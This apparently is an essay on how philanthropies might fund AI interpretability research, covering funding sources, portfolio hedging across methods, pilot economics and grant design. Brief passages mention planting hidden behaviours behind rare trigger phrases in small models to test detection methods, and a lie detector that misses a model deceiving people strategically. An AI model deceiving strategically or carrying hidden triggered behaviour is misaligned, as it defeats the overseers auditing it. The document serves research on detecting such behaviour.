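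Investors have become another large source of money. Goodfire, the clearest example, raised $7 million in its seed round. Menlo Ventures led a later $50 million round, in which Anthropic also invested, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a further $150 million raised at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

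Goodfire is building a platform to debug, reshape and monitor models, and to extract scientific knowledge from them. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. It says it has halved how often a language model makes things up, and has found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. It also pays for basic research, such as the work on neurons. Investors can turn a method into a product that many organisations use, but their return depends on what customers will buy, and a hospital's needs may have little to do with the dangers of advanced AI.

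In the autumn of 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than four times its valuation in its $150 million round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. The price suggests that philanthropies can't outbid AI companies for the same people, though an acquisition would not have added $5 billion to research, since most of the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders.

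The two companies are working together anyway. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess its models from within. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

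Philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute pay for safety research at universities and nonprofit groups. There seems to be no public total for what they spend on interpretability. Among funders, only governments can require companies to give outside researchers access to their models. They can also pay for academic posts that outlast the popularity of any one method. Philanthropies can usually move faster than governments, and they don't need a product to sell.

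### What does a philanthropic dollar add?

A funder needs only to ask which useful work current companies and investors will leave undone. It doesn't have to settle the debate over the traditional argument for public funding, which is that companies invest too little in research. Richard Nelson, an economist who worked at RAND, made that argument in 1959. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, he later called such reasoning about market failure a "disastrous way to think about the role of the state".

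If a project is worth V and there is a probability a that somebody else would have paid for it, a grant adds

V × (1 − a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better tool for debugging models is worth 10 and has a 90% chance of attracting investors without a grant. A grant for it then adds an expected value of 1, which is 10% of 10. If a comparison of that tool with a linear probe is worth only 4 but has a 25% chance of finding another funder, a grant for it adds 3. A million dollars would have increased Goodfire's last funding round by less than 1%, but it could pay for several independent comparisons.

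Comparisons between methods are a good use of philanthropic money because the people best placed to pay for them can be hurt by the results. A company that sells a tool doesn't want a published comparison to show that a simple classifier does the same job. Negative results, public datasets and tests on open models are hard to sell for similar reasons.

If experienced researchers are scarce, extra money can achieve less because a grant may move someone from one employer to another. The grant's value then depends on what that person would have done otherwise. A funder can reduce this problem by paying people from neighbouring fields to compare methods, since they already know how to build a strong classifier and have no favourite interpretability method.

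### Hedging by assumption

A funder who divides money equally between SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders is diversifying very little, because the three methods are closely related. Crosscoders, for example, differ from SAEs in using one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers or models. All three methods assume that features are directions, that few features are active at once, and that training will find the features a model actually uses. If one of those assumptions is badly wrong, all three will suffer. Google DeepMind's team found that transcoders and crosscoders had strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs.

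Suppose that two methods each have a 30% chance of working. Both need an assumption that is 50% likely to be true, and if it is true, each has a 60% chance of working independently of the other. The chance that at least one works is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 42%

If the two methods had nothing in common, the chance would be

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

Adding methods that rely on the same assumption can never raise the total above 50%. Three such methods would give 47%, compared with 66% for three independent methods.

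Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a funder can estimate how closely two methods are linked by asking an expert how likely they would think one was to work if they learned that the other had failed. In the example with a shared assumption, that estimate falls from 30% to 17%. So an independent method with a 20% chance of working would be a better addition to the portfolio than a second method with a 30% chance that shares the assumption.

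The table lists the main things that have to be true for each method to help with safety.

| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders | Features are directions, few are active at once, and training finds the ones the model uses |
| Reading neurons | Most neurons have one main job, and software can pick out the important ones |
| Natural language autoencoders | Words can express what an activation represents, and auditors can recognise invented claims |
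| Weight decomposition | Only a few parts of the weights matter on each input |
| Linear probes | Someone can label enough examples of the behaviour |
| Varied prompts and other text-only methods | The model's words or actions give the problem away |

Weight decomposition and the SAE family share some risk, because both depend on models using only a few components at a time. Linear probes and varied prompts have very different weaknesses, so funding both is a good hedge. Every method in the table depends to some extent on future models resembling today's, so a funder can't escape that risk by moving money between methods.

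SAEs and neurons are an unusual pair because the arguments for them conflict. If neurons are mostly clean, as Cammarata believes, SAEs lose their original purpose. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that when only one approach can be right, the results of competing projects may be negatively correlated. If two methods each had a 30% chance of working and could not both work, funding both would give a 60% chance of success. SAEs would still have some uses if neurons were clean, so the conflict is only partial, but SAEs and neurons are still a better pair to fund than an SAE and a crosscoder.

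### Why researchers crowd together

Researchers won't necessarily spread out across methods. Dasgupta and Maskin modeled two teams competing for a reward that goes entirely to the winner, where society benefits equally whichever team succeeds. If one team moves to a different approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the first team fails. Society benefits from that move, but the team that made it gets no reward for it. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that the teams in this model choose projects that are more similar than is best for society.

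In a simplified example, two teams use the same approach, which has a 30% chance of working for both and otherwise fails for both. They split the credit if both succeed, so each can expect 15% of the full credit. If one team switched to an independent approach with a 10% chance of working, its expected credit would fall to 8.5%. It therefore keeps the shared approach, even though switching would raise the chance that at least one team succeeds from 30% to 37%.

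A funder could persuade the team to switch by paying for the unusual approach and promising to publish the result even if it fails. This matters less where teams share credit generously, and in science a second team that confirms a result has done something useful. The model doesn't support funding risk for its own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin found that in many cases competition already leads teams to choose projects that are too risky.

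### Paying for a pilot first

Suppose a research programme costs 10 and has a 30% chance of producing something worth 25. On average it returns 7.5, a loss of 2.5, so a funder who has to decide today should not fund it.

Now suppose that a pilot costing 1 gives a positive result for 80% of the programmes that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Out of 100 programmes, 30 would succeed and 24 of these pass the pilot. The other 70 would fail and 14 of these pass. The funder pays for the full programme only after a pass, which happens 38% of the time. The average result is

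0.24 × 25 − 0.38 × 10 − 1 = 1.2

The pilot turns an average loss of 2.5 into an average gain of 1.2 entirely because the funder avoids paying for 56 of the 70 failures. It doesn't make the research any more likely to succeed. A pilot that passed 60% of the successes and 40% of the failures would be worthless here, because the programmes it selected would still lose money on average.

The best decision depends on the chance of success, p. Funding the programme immediately is worth 25p − 10 on average. Running the pilot first is worth

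25 × 0.8p − 10 × (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) − 1 = 14p − 3

With these costs, a funder should decline a programme whose chance of success is below about 21%, pay for a pilot between 21% and 64%, and fund the whole programme at once above 64%. A forecaster therefore doesn't need to be very precise, since estimates of 30% and 50% both lead to a pilot.

### Several methods at once, or one after another?

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) studied a similar problem for the US Air Force, which often had several possible designs for a new aircraft. He concluded that it may be most efficient to run projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages. This was most clearly worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. All three conditions hold for interpretability, if we think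 of a prototype as a small study and the finished system as a tool that works on commercial models.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then reveal whether the design is a good one, which has a 40% chance and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. Two prototypes built at the same time have a 64% chance of including at least one good design, so the expected cost is

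20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million

This is less than the $90 million expected for a single prototype. The Air Force could also build up to three prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good one.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
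| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Running projects one at a time is cheapest if time doesn't matter, but building three at once is better when each month of delay costs $1 million. For interpretability, how much delay matters depends on how soon dangerous models might arrive. A funder who expects them within five years should run pilots in parallel, while one who expects them in 30 years has time to learn from each pilot before starting the next. Scherer adds that the case for going one at a time is stronger when a finished project gives later ones a better chance. Parallel research makes more sense when teams learn from each other as they work.

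If a funder has only enough money or staff for one test at a time, the order matters. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for a searcher who pays to learn the value of each option and finally keeps only one. The searcher calculates a reservation value z for each option, by solving

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of the test, X is the unknown value of the option and E is the average over everything that might happen. The searcher tests the option with the highest z first, and stops once the best value found so far is at least as high as every remaining z. For a method that is worth R with probability p and otherwise worth nothing, the formula becomes z = R − c/p.

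Suppose both tests cost 1. A modest improvement to probes has a 50% chance of being worth 10, so its z is 8. An unusual new method has a 10% chance of being worth 40, so its z is 30. The funder should test the unusual method first, even though the probe improvement has the higher expected value (5 against 4). If the unusual method works, the funder doesn't need to test the probe improvement. If the funder starts with the probe improvement, the unusual method is still worth testing, whatever the result. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) discusses an example in which an option with a higher expected value, a lower cost and less variation should still come second.

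The gain from the better order is small in this case, 6.6 against 6.5, but the same reasoning suggests that long shots are often worth testing early if the test is cheap. Weitzman's rule doesn't fit interpretability exactly, because it assumes the options are independent and only the best one counts. A failed test of SAEs should also lower expectations for crosscoders, and a linear probe can be most useful in combination with a larger classifier.

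### What to write into the grant

A pilot is useful only if it can fail. Suppose a team asks for $2.5 million to scale up weight decomposition, and the funder offers $250,000 for a nine-month pilot. The grant agreement could require the test with rare trigger phrases and name an independent team to plant a different behaviour in each of 20 small models. The grantees wouldn't know the phrases or the behaviours.

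The independent team also chooses a baseline and runs it before the grantees begin, so that nobody can weaken it later. Here the baseline could be a comparison of each model's neurons before and after fine-tuning. If this finds eight of the 20 behaviours, the funder might require weight decomposition to find at least 11, with the same computing budget and the same limit on false alarms.

The number of test cases largely determines how informative the pilot is. Suppose a method worth scaling up has a 60% chance of finding each behaviour, and one not worth scaling up has a 40% chance, the same as the baseline. With 20 models and a pass mark of 11, the better method passes about 76% of the time and the worse one about 13%. With five models and a pass mark of three, those figures are 68% and 32%. In the earlier example, the larger test would be worth about 2.5 before subtracting its cost and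 the smaller one only about 0.85, so a funder could lose more by choosing the smaller test than it saves.

The developers may complain, sometimes rightly, that outsiders used their method badly, so they should run it themselves while the independent team withholds the answers and scores the results. The funder should ask prospective testers who else pays them. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire and OpenAI is working with it, so people who appear to be outsiders may have an interest in the result.

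A review date prevents a weak project from continuing only because nobody has decided to end it. Google DeepMind's team suggests consulting someone outside the project at the review. The team would allow one extension, with its length set in advance, if the project hasn't yet found a task on which its ideas make a difference. The team's own two-week limit would be too short for a university group, which may need six to nine months because it has to hire staff and obtain computing power. The agreement should also require the group to publish its result, because even a failure will help other funders.

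### When to stop and when to restart

At a review, a funder should ignore money already spent and compare the cost of finishing with the chance that the rest of the work will succeed. In the earlier example, a programme that costs 10 and might return 25 needs a 40% chance of success to be worth starting without a pilot. Once the team has spent 6, finishing costs only 4, so a 16% chance is enough. A funder therefore has good reason to put the hardest test early, when stopping still saves most of the money.

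The right response to a failed test depends on why the method failed. If it does clearly worse than the baseline, the funder should stop paying to scale it up. If the method and the baseline both find almost everything, the task was too easy and the funder should choose a harder one. If the team never completes a fair test, the funder should grant the single extension, then treat the lack of a result as a failure.

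When a funder stops a programme, it should keep paying people for a few more months so that students can finish their work and researchers can find other jobs. They can also publish their code and trained models, which makes it much less expensive to test the method again later. For example, researchers could try new ways of steering with SAEs in 2025 and 2026 because trained SAEs for Gemma 2 were already public.

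A funder should expect to stop some good programmes by mistake. In the pilot example, 6 of the 62 programmes that fail the pilot would have succeeded, so a programme that fails still has nearly a 10% chance of success. A second pilot becomes worthwhile when new evidence raises that chance above 21%. The evidence would have to be about two and a half times as likely to appear if the programme would succeed as if it would fail. The second pilot also has to test the programme in a different way, because repeating the first test may produce the same errors.

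The agreement can specify in advance what kind of evidence would justify a new pilot. For example, if a method failed because its latents were badly chosen, an independent result showing that a better choice roughly doubles its score would be enough. The 2026 result in which well-chosen SAE latents steered a model about as well as fine-tuning is evidence of this kind. It would justify funding a direct comparison under the same conditions, but not a return to 2024 spending levels.

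A method can recover after a funder drops it, as centrifuges did after the US government rejected them for making the atomic bomb. In 1942 the government was supporting five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and Scherer notes that their ranking by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in late 1941, but they proved too difficult, and the government cancelled the planned plant in November 1942. Decades later, they became the method that poorer countries preferred. The government was probably right to stop, since it needed a bomb quickly, but it would have been wrong to conclude that centrifuges could never work.

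### What if researchers game the test?

Once funding depends on scores on a task, researchers have a reason to improve their scores without solving the underlying problem. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

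The funder can fix the type of task and the scoring rules in advance while keeping the test cases secret. Researchers then know what they have to achieve but can't adjust their method to particular examples. Scoring the method on both public and secret cases also helps. If it finds 80% of the behaviours in the public set and 50% in the secret one, much of its apparent success comes from familiarity with the public set.

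Secret cases don't help if the task is a poor substitute for the real problem. Because fine-tuning leaves traces, a method may be excellent at finding behaviours planted by fine-tuning but poor at finding those that arose by accident. Before the grant begins, the funder could pay someone to look for ways a method could pass the test without being useful. The funder should also be willing to replace the task at the next stage, but not during a pilot.

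A funder wouldn't prevent gaming by refusing to use tasks, because researchers would still compete on other metrics, as they did on the reconstruction error of SAEs. With a flawed task, outsiders can at least argue about whether it represents something they want.

### Do these rules kill slow discoveries?

A pilot can do more harm than good when success is valuable enough. The pilot in the example rejects a fifth of the programmes that would have succeeded. If a success is worth 25, that loss is acceptable because the pilot also avoids most of the failures. If a success is worth R, funding every programme in full returns 0.3R − 10 on average, and using the pilot returns 0.24R − 4.8, so the pilot is better only while R is below about 87. For a discovery worth 100, a funder should fund the whole programme without a pilot, because losing 6 successes in every 100 programmes outweighs the money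 the pilot saves.

A pilot may also be much less accurate for slow research. A theory that will take ten years to become useful could easily fail every practical test in its first year, just as a bad theory would. A near-complete account of how a model works might be very valuable but very slow to produce.

Every applicant can claim that success would be worth 100. If funders always accepted this argument, no project would face a test. A funder can avoid judging the claim for each grant by setting aside a fixed share of the budget for open-ended work. Applicants then compete with one another for that share, and no one has to claim that a theory of how networks learn will beat a linear probe in the near term.

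A funder should still check open-ended grants against evidence. It could support a researcher for three years and ask each year for a surprising and correct prediction about a model. A run of failed predictions would be a reason not to renew the grant, but the lack of a practical tool wouldn't be.

A fifth of a philanthropic budget seems a reasonable starting point for open-ended research, though there is no formula for the right share. Google DeepMind's team thinks researchers already do too much open-ended work, but Anthropic's shift towards urgent safety problems may leave less of it, and companies that pay for basic research can withdraw when business gets difficult. The share should rise if companies cut basic research further, and fall if investors like Goodfire's pay for more of it.

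### Test sets that serve every method

A good test set stays useful whichever method turns out to be best. AuditBench, for example, let researchers compare many sets of tools on the same models. If each team had built its own models, the comparison would have cost more and the ranking would have been hard to trust.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shared test set costs 2 and reduces the cost of each pilot from 1 to 0.5. It pays for itself after four pilots. It also makes it worthwhile to test ideas that are less likely to succeed. In the earlier calculation, the lowest chance of success that justifies a pilot falls from 21% to 18%.

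If all the pilots share test sets built from models with planted behaviours, and such models turn out to be unrepresentative, the funder will make the same mistake about every method. It is therefore worth funding at least two kinds of test. One could use planted behaviours, where researchers know the right answer. Another could use real incidents that investigators have already explained, with the explanation withheld from the people being tested. Real incidents are fewer and messier, but no one designed them to suit a method. AI companies would have to supply many of them, and a government could make that a condition of working with it.

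Test sets also need money for upkeep. Once a set has been public for a year, new language models may have been trained on text about it, and some of its problems will have become too easy. If a grant pays only for the initial release, funders will soon be relying on an outdated test.

### Dividing $10 million

A philanthropy with $10 million for the next two or three years might spend $1.5 million on shared test sets and independent comparisons, $2 million on open-ended work, and $1.5 million on six pilots at $250,000 each. It could hold back the remaining $5 million until the pilots produce results. That would be enough to fund further work on two methods, at $2.5 million each.

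The pilots should cover different assumptions. Five could test neurons, natural language autoencoders, monitors for unwritten reasoning, weight decomposition, and one method from the SAE family. The sixth could test an agent that investigates models using only their text, since safety teams may not need a model's internals for much of this work. Linear probes for detecting misuse don't need a pilot, because AI companies already use them and have good reason to keep paying for them.

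If each pilot has a 38% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, and the results are independent, two or three will pass on average. There is about a 41% chance that more than two will pass, and the funder will then have to choose two of them. It should give some preference to a pair that relies on different assumptions, even if another pair has slightly higher scores. If none pass, which has a 6% chance of happening, the funder should keep the $5 million for another round of pilots rather than award it to the method that came closest.
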